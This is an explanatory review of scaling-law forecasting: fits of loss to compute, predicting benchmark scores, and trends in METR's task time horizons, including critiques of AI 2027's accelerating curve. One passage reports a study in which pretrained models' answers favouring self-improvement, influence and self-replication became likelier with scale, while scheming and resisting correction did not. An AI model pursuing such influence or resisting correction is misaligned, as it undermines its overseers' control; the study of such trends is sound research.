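Videau and colleagues tested their formula on Farseer, a published grid of 404 runs named after the nine-parameter formula its creators proposed. They selected 14 groups of runs, each with a constant number of training tokens per weight, and held out the eight runs with the most compute in each group. They fitted every formula to the runs with less compute. The table shows the average error on the 112 held-out runs.

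| Formula | Parameters | 1.8–7 tokens per weight | 10–40 tokens per weight | 56–158 tokens per weight | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 1.52% | 3.47% | 1.94% | 2.34% |
| Farseer | 9 | 0.46% | 1.20% | 0.73% | 0.80% |
| Skaling | 6 | 0.45% | 0.88% | 0.42% | 0.60% |
| Separate power law for each group | 3 per group | 1.32% | 0.77% | 0.86% | 0.99% |

The Chinchilla formula had its largest error in the middle range of tokens per weight, which includes the 20 that its users usually recommend. Testing on randomly held-out runs inside the grid did not reveal this error, since the formula accounted for 99.5% of the variation in loss on those runs.

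The separate power laws did slightly better than Skaling in the middle range, with only three parameters each. A rigid formula can work well if it describes only one kind of run. But each of these laws covers a single ratio of tokens to weights, so a developer cannot use them to decide how to divide compute between model size and data.

Skaling's advantage varied between data sets. On seven still larger Farseer runs, with up to 25 billion weights, its average error was 2.3%, against 2.5% for Chinchilla. On three large runs that Videau and colleagues trained themselves, Skaling's error was 0.7%, against 5.2% for Chinchilla. On the original Chinchilla runs and a set of runs on computer code, *k* was between 0.77 and 0.90, and the two formulas predicted about equally well.

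Small differences in predicted loss can lead to very different training recommendations. At ten times the compute of the Farseer runs, Chinchilla's and Skaling's estimates of the best number of tokens per weight differ by a factor of about ten. Whether the best number rises or falls with compute is also uncertain. It falls when Skaling is fitted to the Farseer runs, but rises when Skaling is fitted to Videau and colleagues' own runs.

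Bryant and Liu changed the Chinchilla formula in a different way, to cover systems that train on the same data many times:

*L* = *E* + (*L*₀ − *E*) *h*/(1 + *h*), with *h* = *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*T*^β + *cN*^γ/*D*^δ.

*T* counts all training examples, including repeats, while *D* counts only distinct ones. *L*₀ is the loss of a system that has learned nothing, and the fraction *h*/(1 + *h*) keeps the predicted loss between *E* and *L*₀. The last term in *h* is the overfitting term, which lets the curve turn upwards.

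On the original Chinchilla runs, this formula did worse than the Chinchilla formula under a random split, with an average error of about 2.8% against 1.7%. It did better on the held-out runs with the most compute, where its average error was 0.8% against 2.3%. Under the random split, its error on the five held-out parts ranged from 0.5% to 9%. The formula has eight parameters, and its fit seems to have been unstable when certain runs were missing.

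Bryant and Liu also removed or simplified each addition in turn. The overfitting term was essential for image classifiers that had trained repeatedly on small data sets. On CIFAR-100, a standard image collection, predictions for the highest-compute runs were typically off by a factor of 1.09 with the term and 1.84 without it. In the published language-model runs, the term usually mattered less, and a simpler version with one exponent in place of γ and δ did slightly better overall. The amount of distinct data and the length of training mostly rise together in those runs, so they provide little information about the extra exponent.

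Including the upper limit *L*₀ reduced the high-compute error on several of the language-model sets, but raised it from about 12% to 18% on the TinyStories runs. An extra term seems to help most when the fitted runs show the behaviour it describes.

Most of these tests hold out runs that already exist. Uslu and colleagues instead fitted the Chinchilla formula to 136 runs, forecast the loss of five larger systems, and then trained them. The largest used 113 times the compute of any run in the fit. The largest forecast error was 0.66% and the average was 0.26%, although the fit had not determined *A*, α or the floor. Errors in these values partly cancel, so a forecast can be accurate even when the parameters are not.

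The test was easier than the 113-fold range suggests. The five measured losses were all between 0.758 and 0.786, so a guess of 0.77 for every system would have been off by at most about 2%. The fall in loss from the smallest of the five systems to the largest is more informative, and it was predicted to be 0.024 and measured at 0.028. The test also used training loss, and the five systems went through their data about 2.8 times, so memorisation could have lowered the measured losses.

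### Why errors at the ends of the range do most damage

Lourie and colleagues calculated how an error in one small run affects the forecast for a large one. They took the simple case of a power law with a known floor, which is a straight line when both loss above the floor and size are on logarithmic scales. The forecast is then a weighted sum of the measured values. The weight on measurement *j* is

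*h*ⱼ = 1/*K* + (*u*\* − *ū*)(*u*ⱼ − *ū*)/*S*,

where *K* is the number of sizes in the fit, *u*ⱼ is the logarithm of size *j*, *ū* is the average of these logarithms, *S* is the sum of their squared distances from that average, and *u*\* is the logarithm of the size in the forecast.

Lourie and colleagues fitted systems of about 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters and tested the result at 268 million. For those sizes, the formula gives the measured values weights of −1.1, −0.2, 0.7 and 1.6. A measurement that is 1% too high therefore raises the forecast by about 1.6% if it comes from the largest fitted system, but lowers it by about 1.1% if it comes from the smallest and 0.2% if it comes from the second smallest.

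The smallest systems are also the hardest to measure, because their loss depends heavily on training settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Lourie and colleagues tried many random combinations of settings at each size. The share of combinations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss was 7.9% at 4 million weights and 28.1% at 134 million. A short search for good settings is therefore likely to leave the smallest system's loss too high, which makes the fitted line too steep and the forecast for larger systems too optimistic.

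The fitted laws depended heavily on how many combinations were tried at each size. With 4, no law was visible. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Reducing the learning rate towards the end of each run also cut the squared error at 268 million weights by 98%.

Better tuning still left the floor uncertain. Lourie and colleagues compared two network designs, one that rescales its internal signals before each main processing step and one that rescales them afterwards. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, the fitted laws predicted that the second would overtake the first at sizes beyond those tested, but when they required both to have the same floor, the first stayed ahead. They could not tell from their data which assumption was right. They preferred the first design partly because it did better at the sizes they had measured, where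 the fitted laws are most reliable.

### When the training recipe changes

These tests keep the training recipe fixed (the kind of network, the kind of data and the rules for choosing settings), apart from incidental differences such as the number of passes over the data. Bryant and Liu treat each fit as valid only for its own recipe, and Zhao and Ren note that a new training method or new data can change both the floor and the slope.

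In November 2026, OpenAI published losses on its own code for systems with different recipes. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to fall sharply with GPT-5.3. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI describes a steep acceleration in 2026 and attributes it mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to AI doing more of the research.

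A scaling law for a single training recipe would normally predict that loss falls by less each year if compute grows by the same percentage each year. With Hoffmann's published exponents and the best split of compute between model size and data, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor. The next tenfold increase removes about 30% of what is left, which is a smaller amount.

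Part of the acceleration could be a measurement error. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which can change the average loss per token even if the system predicts the text equally well. The held-out sample is also small. thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, but thezvi doubts this.

Even if the acceleration is real, it does not show that the Chinchilla formula fails for any one recipe, because the series has only one loss per system and the recipes change across it. To test the formula, OpenAI would need to train small systems with the 2026 recipe, fit the formula to their losses, and compare its forecast with the loss of a large system trained in the same way.

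The acceleration does count against extending the earlier trend. A forecaster who extended the losses from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 would have expected little improvement in 2026. That forecast depends on how quickly developers find better recipes and add compute, and small runs with an old recipe give no information about either.

The faster trend of 2026 is hard to extend reliably because nobody knows how far the loss can fall. According to Mint's *Explained*, OpenAI accepts that some of its code is inherently unpredictable but does not know how much. The company expects loss to fall more slowly as systems approach the lower limit, but also expects each small reduction near that limit to bring a larger gain in capability.

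## Predicting benchmark scores from loss or compute

A developer who can forecast a system's loss may still not be able to forecast its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. Scores must stay between 0 and 100%, so the curve has to level off at both ends. On a test with four options per question, random guessing scores about 25%, and small systems may all score close to that, which leaves no trend to extend. The marking rule also affects the shape of the curve.

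### How marking can turn a steady rise into a jump

Suppose a correct answer takes ten steps, and a system gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If it gets credit only when all ten steps are right, it succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting a step right | Average steps right out of ten | All-or-nothing score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.03 |
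| 0.80 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

When *p* rises from 0.80 to 0.95 per step, the score rises from 0.11 to 0.60. Progress at lower values of *p* is hard to detect, because a system with *p* = 0.50 has an 82% chance of scoring zero on a test of 200 such questions. Small errors in forecasting *p* also produce larger errors in the predicted score. A forecaster who expects *p* to be 0.93 when it is really 0.95 will predict a score of 0.48 instead of 0.60.

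In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei et al. (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the apparent jumps came from how answers were scored. They tested GPT-3 models of four sizes on arithmetic problems. When they gave credit only for exact answers, scores on problems with longer answers stayed near zero and then jumped. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact answers. More than 92% of the jumps previously identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under just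 two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that smooth measures can improve for reasons unrelated to answering the questions. For example, on a four-option test with the right answers spread evenly across the options, a system that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score (a squared error, so lower is better) of 1.5. A system that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, although neither has learned anything about the questions. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), adds that jumps remain on some tasks, such as modular arithmetic, whatever the measure. If users need the whole answer to be right, the all-or-nothing score is still the one to forecast.

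A multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities a system gives to the wrong options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how such a score is calculated. The log-probability of the right answer is converted to a probability and rescaled against the listed options, and the system gets a mark if the right option comes out highest. Across five families of systems and twelve tests, the correlation with compute weakened over these steps. For example, if a larger system raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 3% but raises that of one wrong option from 0.8% to 4%, it now gets the question wrong, even though its loss on the right answer has fallen.

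The question format also affects how well compute predicts loss. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared formats for MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. Compute explained 28% of the variation in loss when systems answered with only a letter, and 61% when they gave the letter and the full text of the option. The best accuracy was nearly the same in both formats.

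### Predicting loss first, then the score

The two-stage method uses one curve to predict loss from compute, or from size and data, and another to predict the score from loss. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 16 small systems, with 190 million to 1.3 billion weights, to predict how two larger systems, with 7 and 13 billion weights, would score on eight multiple-choice tests. Training the larger systems took about 80 and 200 times as much compute as training the largest small one.

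For the first stage they fitted the Chinchilla formula to the loss on each test's correct answers. For the second they used an S-shaped curve,

score = *b* + *a*/(1 + e^(−*k*(*L* − *L*₀))),

where *L* is the loss and *L*₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve. With *k* negative, the score rises from *b*, near the guessing rate, to *a* + *b* as loss falls. The average error was 3.8 points for the 7-billion-weight system and 4.2 points for the other. On four of the eight tests, both forecasts were within 2 points.

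An error in the predicted loss changes the predicted score by roughly that error times the slope of the second curve, which is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends. For the larger system, the predicted loss on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, was off by 9.4%, and the predicted score by 17.5%. On CommonsenseQA, the predicted loss was off by 18.5% but the predicted score by only 4.7%, either because the curve was shallow there or because the errors of the two stages partly cancelled. Even when given the true losses, the second curve missed the larger system's scores by 3.5% on average.

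The second stage also assumes that systems with equal loss get equal scores. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), runs of several sizes and training strategies all fell on one curve, which supports this assumption. Lourie and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on small-scale experiments, cite evidence that the relation between loss and score also holds across architectures, as long as the training data stay the same.

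The relationship between loss and benchmark score can fail to hold across different training data. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared systems trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On a test of conversational question answering, the RedPajama systems scored higher for a given loss on C4 text, but the C4 systems scored higher for a given loss on programming code.

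*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested the second stage alone by giving the S-shaped curves the true loss. The curves were off by 3.6 points on average over 66 tests, and their error was about four times as large on unfamiliar kinds of system as on new runs of familiar ones. Hu and colleagues also trained a neural network to make the same forecasts, and it was off by 2.0 points. But the network was also given each system's scores from the first fifth of that system's training, so its lower error did not come only from a more flexible shape.

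Average scores over many tests are easier to forecast than individual scores because errors on individual tests partly cancel. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) combined two-stage forecasts for 17 tests and predicted an overall score of 0.3837 for a held-out system that scored 0.3865.

### Predicting the score directly

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, leave out loss altogether. They first rescale each multiple-choice score so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1. Then they fit

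−ln *Q* = *A*/*C*^α,

where *Q* is the score and *C* the compute. If α is 0.3, each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln *Q*. Successive tenfold increases could then give scores of 0.2%, 4%, 20%, 45%, 67% and 82%, an S-shape from only two parameters.

Krajewski and colleagues chose this formula because it fitted the data, but the ten-step example gives a reason to expect it. The all-or-nothing score is *p*¹⁰, and its logarithm is ten times the logarithm of *p*. If −ln *p* falls as a power law in compute, −ln(*p*¹⁰) therefore falls as a power law with the same exponent.

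They fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. In a comparison of methods, its average error was 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-stage method. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A broken power law fitted directly to the scores matched the smaller runs more closely but missed the larger ones by 2.0 points, which is consistent with mild overfitting.

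Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-stage method's errors to compounding, but its curves also fitted the smaller runs less well on average than the direct law did, so compounding may not be the whole explanation. For the direct law, they left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, so a developer can't use it until some systems have begun to succeed. The law also assumes that a perfect score is possible, which mislabelled questions can prevent, though they also offer a version with a lower maximum score.

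### Whether the studies conflict

The case against predictability rests largely on a count by Lourie and colleagues (2025). They re-examined 46 benchmarks from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), which trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Scores followed a straight line against transformed loss on only 18 of the benchmarks (39%). On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend. The 2024 paper predicted error averaged over benchmarks, so both results can be right.

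The 39% figure comes from classifying curves by shape. Lourie and colleagues did not hold out larger systems or measure extrapolation error, although later papers often cite the figure as if they had. Some of the irregular tests follow an S-shaped curve, which a different formula might predict well. The shapes also depend on the experimental setup. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one set of experiments but improved steadily in another, which differed in the number of answer options and in other ways.

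Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measured extrapolation error in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They followed one system through training, fitted curves to its early scores on ten tests, and predicted its final scores after about 18 times as much training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, every curve fitted the early scores well, but the one based on loss predicted a final score 9 points too high. Measures of how well the system predicted the text of worked solutions gave better forecasts on average, though not on every test.

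| Study | What it tested | Distance | Average held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagia and colleagues | Two-stage method, 8 tests | About 80 and 200 times the compute | 3.8 and 4.2 points |
| Lourie and colleagues (2025) | Shape of the loss-to-score curve, 46 tests | No extrapolation | Not measured |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Direct law, 12 tests | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 1.5 to 2.0 points |
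| Patel and colleagues | Curves from loss, compute and worked solutions, 10 tests | About 18 times the training | 5.9, 5.5 and 2.4 points |

Results for the direct method conflict more sharply. Bhagia and colleagues also tried to predict scores in a single step from model size and data, and missed by more than 30 points on average. But they were forecasting much further ahead, for models with far more training tokens per parameter. Krajewski and colleagues kept that ratio fixed in their main test. Their result favours direct prediction for short extrapolations with an unchanged training recipe, but it doesn't show which method would do better at a hundred times the compute.

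### When small systems score near zero

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the test easier so that small systems have scores to measure. One way is to show the system part of a worked solution. Another is to let a stronger system, which has seen the solution, influence its choice of each token. They then fit one S-shaped curve in which the score depends on

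β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃,

where *C* is the logarithm of compute and *H* is the amount of help. To forecast a larger system's ordinary score, they set *H* to zero.

The curve fitted to systems trained with at most 10²⁰ operations predicted the GSM8K score of a system trained with 10²³ to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small systems missed by 13 points, and adding systems trained with up to 10²² operations reduced the error only to 12. Across several families of systems and three tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

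That comparison covers cases where some systems scored zero without help and others did not, which are especially hard to predict with an ordinary curve. The method also needs worked solutions, and it assumes that a given amount of help has the same effect as a fixed increase in compute at every scale. The data fit this assumption better for some systems and types of hint than for others.

### Scores on tests of risky behaviour

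Held and colleagues studied how risk-related answers change with scale, using 255 systems trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations on three collections of text. They fitted relative scaling laws, which follow the ratio between two errors:

*G*(*C*) = γ*C*^Δβ.

Here γ sets the initial gap, and Δβ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. In one example, systems predicted Nigerian English better than Singaporean English at small scale, but the order reversed at about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Comparing only small systems would have given the wrong order for larger ones.

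The risk test used 154 sets of questions from Anthropic and measured the average probability that a system gave to the riskier answer, which stayed between about 49% and 53%. Answers that favoured self-improvement, influence and self-replication became more likely with compute. The probability of answers that favoured scheming changed by at most 0.06 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the probability of answers that favoured resisting correction fell by 0.03 to 0.39 points.

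Held and colleagues conclude that scale by itself increases some risks but not scheming or resistance to correction. Their evidence for this is much weaker for larger systems than for the range they tested. They checked their forecasts of MMLU accuracy against other developers' systems but did not test the risk trends on held-out larger systems. A system that doesn't understand the questions may also score near 50%, so a flat trend could be the bottom of an S-shaped curve.

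The systems also lacked post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a system to follow instructions and behave as they intend. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found that on a knowledge test, systems without post-training scored close to the best post-trained systems with the same compute, but on maths and instruction-following they scored well below them. Post-training may change answers about shutdown or influence at least as much, because developers can train for them directly.

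Zhang and colleagues also fitted curves to the best scores of systems from one period and tested them on systems from the next, within the same range of compute. The curves remained accurate on four of six tests, but on hard maths problems more of the newer systems than expected scored above the old curve. A more flexible family of curves did no better.

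## Trends over calendar time: exponential, faster than exponential or levelling off

Forecasting capability from release date does not require an estimate of a future system's compute. The date is a proxy for everything that changes from year to year, including compute, training recipes and spending, so no theory of training determines the curve's shape. METR's time horizons also have no known ceiling, so disagreements about their future trend are largely about which model family to fit.

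METR works in two stages. It first estimates each system's 50% horizon from an S-shaped curve of success rate against the logarithm of task length. It then fits a straight line to these horizons on a logarithmic scale:

log₂ *h* = *a* + *d*/*T*.

According to METR (2026), its original data gave a doubling time of about seven months for the time horizon from 2019 to 2025. *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for systems released in 2024 and 2025. Over three years, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 35 at the first rate and about 1,250 at the second, so a forecaster who has chosen an exponential still has to decide which release date the fit should start from.

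METR found that an exponential curve fit the data for systems released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown, and because small changes in the data would shift the estimated ceiling enormously. This sensitivity is a good reason not to forecast a ceiling, but it doesn't make a ceiling less likely.

### Four families that fit equally well

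*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits both stages at once, using a method from educational testing. Each system has an ability and each task has a difficulty, and the chance of success rises with ability minus difficulty. Difficulty increases with the logarithm of the time humans take, plus a random amount because tasks of the same length are not equally hard. Ability is modelled as one of four functions of release date: a straight line (which makes the horizon grow exponentially), a quadratic, a power law that can bend up or down, or an S-curve with a ceiling.

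The four families fit about equally well, with leave-one-out scores at most about six points apart. A leave-one-out score estimates how well a family predicts each result from the others, so it tests only interpolation. The families' forecasts differ much more. The table gives the average dates when each curve's 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years, with 95% intervals. The 125-year threshold comes from forecasts of when AI could automate coding.

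| Trend in ability | One month | 95% interval | 125 years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sept 2028 | Mar 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to Oct 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 to Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | July 2028 to Mar 2032 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 to Jan 2029 | June 2030 | Dec 2028 to Jan 2033 |
| S-curve | Almost never | | Almost never | |

The straight-line and quadratic fits differ by ten months at the first threshold and by 31 months at the second. Each interval assumes that its model family is correct. The author adds that all the intervals are too narrow because the fits treat the human times as exact.

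A member of METR's staff replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Refitting all four families to the full data brought their scores even closer, to within about three points, so the older data didn't show which family was best. But the data bend visibly around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024, and no single smooth trend followed that bend well. This suggests that all four families are misspecified over the full period. A forecaster who drops the early systems to avoid the bend has fewer data points for choosing among the four.

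### A curve that levels off, and the systems that came after it

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they posted the paper.

They also proposed a reason for a slowdown. In their two-part model, a system's horizon is

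*h* = γ₁*B*(*d*)(1 + γ₂*R*(*d*)),

where *B* is the capability of the base system and *R* is the gain from training it to reason at length before answering. *R* counts only for systems with that training. If each part follows its own S-curve, the base part passes its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning part in June 2026. Ge and colleagues proved a more general result for several technologies that multiply one another and level off in turn. Total growth looks exponential at first, then slows each time one of them levels off, until a new technology arrives.

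The next table gives the average squared error of each curve on the systems used to fit it. The last column is the square root, roughly the size of a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 |
| Two-part, S-curves | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Two-part, splines (flexible curves) | 512 | 23 |
| Two-part, exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

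The ranking depends heavily on measuring error in minutes. A curve that makes GPT-5's horizon 10% too long, 151 minutes instead of 137, adds 188 to the sum of squared errors. A curve that gives GPT-3.5 ten times its actual horizon of 30 seconds adds only 20. If error were measured on a logarithmic scale, the second error would count almost 600 times as much as the first. A curve can therefore rank first by fitting the last few systems closely, even if it fits the earlier ones badly.

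The uncertainty in METR's estimates, in minutes, grows with the horizon, which favours measuring error on a logarithmic scale. Error in minutes would be the right measure if that uncertainty were the same for every system. The single S-curve had a further advantage because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise the error shown in the table, while METR's line minimises logarithmic error and the two-part curves maximise the probability of the task results. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair and that all the errors are in-sample.

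Later systems quickly exceeded the single S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's estimates near that point, as listed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, were 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, from April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, from July, which implies a ceiling of roughly three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR published that figure in December 2025, seven weeks before the paper appeared, so one test of the curve was already available. On its own it was weak evidence, because the upper limit of the estimate was over 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with an estimate of 12 hours and, as Lee notes, an interval from 5 to 66 hours, all of it above the ceiling.

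The two-part curve stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so results from earlier systems could not distinguish between them. Those results did count against both curves. If GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes doubled every seven months, it would reach only about 7 hours by July, but METR had by then measured Claude Mythos Preview at around 16 hours.

Ge and colleagues presented their curve to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not as a rigorous forecast. They called continued exponential growth plausible and asked for later data to decide between the curves. They nevertheless concluded that growth was not exponential, which the later data contradict. They were right that exponential forecasts are fragile, and the reanalysis with four model families also shows this, without relying on errors measured in minutes.

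### AI 2027's curve and its point of infinity

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes a rapid path to superintelligence. One of its methods for forecasting when a "superhuman coder" will arrive extrapolates the trend in METR's 80% horizon. The method assigns about 40% probability to exponential growth and about 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The AI Futures Project did not write out a formula for the second curve, but titotal derived one in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

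If the first doubling takes *T*₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, the time needed for *n* doublings is a geometric series:

*t* = *T*₀[1 + (1 − α) + … + (1 − α)^(*n*−1)] = (*T*₀/α)[1 − (1 − α)^*n*].

Solving this for *n* and substituting it into *H* = *H*₀2^*n*, where *H*₀ is the starting horizon, gives

*H* = *H*₀(1 − α*t*/*T*₀)^(ln 2/ln(1 − α)).

The exponent is negative, about −6.6 when α is 0.1, so the horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at *t* = *T*₀/α. With that α and the forecast's *T*₀ of 4.5 months, this happens after 45 months. The date doesn't depend on *H*₀, so a starting horizon of one nanosecond would become infinite in the same month as one of 15 minutes.

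| Months from start | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant 4.5-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.9 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 24 | 38 hours | 10 hours |
| 36 | 9,900 hours | 64 hours |
| 42 | 14 million hours | 161 hours |
| 45 | Infinite | 256 hours |

The forecasters use the curve only up to a threshold, before it goes to infinity. But the curve steepens so much on the way that the choice of threshold matters much less than it does for an exponential. Nikola Jurkovic set the threshold at 1.5 months of work and Eli Lifland at ten years. Assuming a working year of 2,000 hours, the accelerating curve passes the first after 29 months and the second after 37, while the exponential passes them after 45 and 73 months.

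The forecast fixed α at 10% with no uncertainty, and titotal saw no good reason for this. It also added a speed-up from AI's help with research to every curve, so even its "exponential" curve grew faster than exponentially. Extrapolated backwards, that speed-up implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's contribution was 3% to 30%.

Another objection to any curve of this kind is that a different curve can fit the same data about as well and give a very different forecast. titotal fitted the accelerating formula and another three-parameter curve to METR's 11 data points and found a negligible difference in fit. The accelerating formula gives an infinite time horizon before 2030, while the other curve gives a horizon of a few months in 2030. Six curves, each with a plausible reason for ignoring certain points, gave dates for a superhuman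 coder ranging from mid-2026 to never.

By titotal's account, Lifland checked the critique for factual errors and accepted some of it, but disagreed about method. He agreed to drop one argument for acceleration and acknowledged that a widely shared graph did not represent the model. His revised version treated α as uncertain and moved his estimates about two years later, to a median of 2030 in the method he preferred. The team also said that the time-horizon method was a simplification it had never favoured. But the preferred method contains the same curve, and the revision raised the probability of eventual acceleration to about 90%.

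One serious argument for acceleration, made by Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that a system which has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also manage several months. titotal counters that long tasks offer far fewer examples to learn from. The horizon data provide little evidence about when, if ever, the horizon would become infinite. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted a curve in which this happens at a finite date, and the estimated date stayed where the prior assumptions had put it.

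Later measurements first counted against the published graph and then partly supported it. A commenter on tdo's page noted that its accelerating line reached 4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, reached 27 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview reached 4 hours in early 2026, longer than either column of the table gives after a year. A forecaster judging the curve in December would have been much more confident that it was wrong than one judging it in May.

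### The case for expecting the trend to continue

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander proposes a default for forecasters who can't choose between curves. He accepts the slogan that every exponential eventually levels off, but argues that this need not happen while the analyst is looking. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters expected the same of solar installation, but both trends mostly continued. Alexander puts Ge and colleagues first in his list of such mistakes.

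Alexander says the best forecast comes from understanding the process behind a trend. Without that, he recommends Lindy's law, by which a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. The reasoning is that an observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life. If it has lasted *a* years, the chance that it ends within the next *s* years is then

*s*/(*a* + *s*).

Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, which makes its age, *a*, seven years. The chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%, and its median remaining life is seven years.

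The answer depends on when the trend is taken to have started. Alexander's own version of the rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape. METR's time horizons began to grow faster in 2024, and Epoch AI's comparison of candidate curves found acceleration on three of four measures. Counting from 2024 makes *a* about two years and raises the chance of a change within the next two years to 50%, though that change could be either a slowdown or a further acceleration.

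The law also doesn't determine which rate will continue. Seven more years of seven-month doublings would multiply horizons by about 4,000, and seven more years of 4.3-month doublings by about 760,000. Alexander's three examples don't show how often trends persist, because he chose cases where forecasters called the end too early. He also mentions a counterexample, the airspeed record, which stopped rising at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. His argument is a good answer to anyone who expects AI progress to level off soon merely because all growth must end, but it gives little support to any particular date projected from METR's trend line.

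### What the task suite can still measure

To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the system fails as well as tasks it completes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which is why its interval extended to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts Mythos Preview's horizon at roughly 16 hours.

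The human times are also least certain for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. A statistician who works with METR recalled hearing that, on some tasks where people had been timed and estimates also existed, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

METR revised the suite in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent systems such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months from GPT-5, they would have reached about 10 hours by then. The trend since 2024 has so far outpaced both the long-run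 exponential and the curves that level off.

That result holds for tasks with checkable answers, but METR also tested systems on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when systems designed new AI tests for METR, its staff judged none of the tests useful, and that the systems did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

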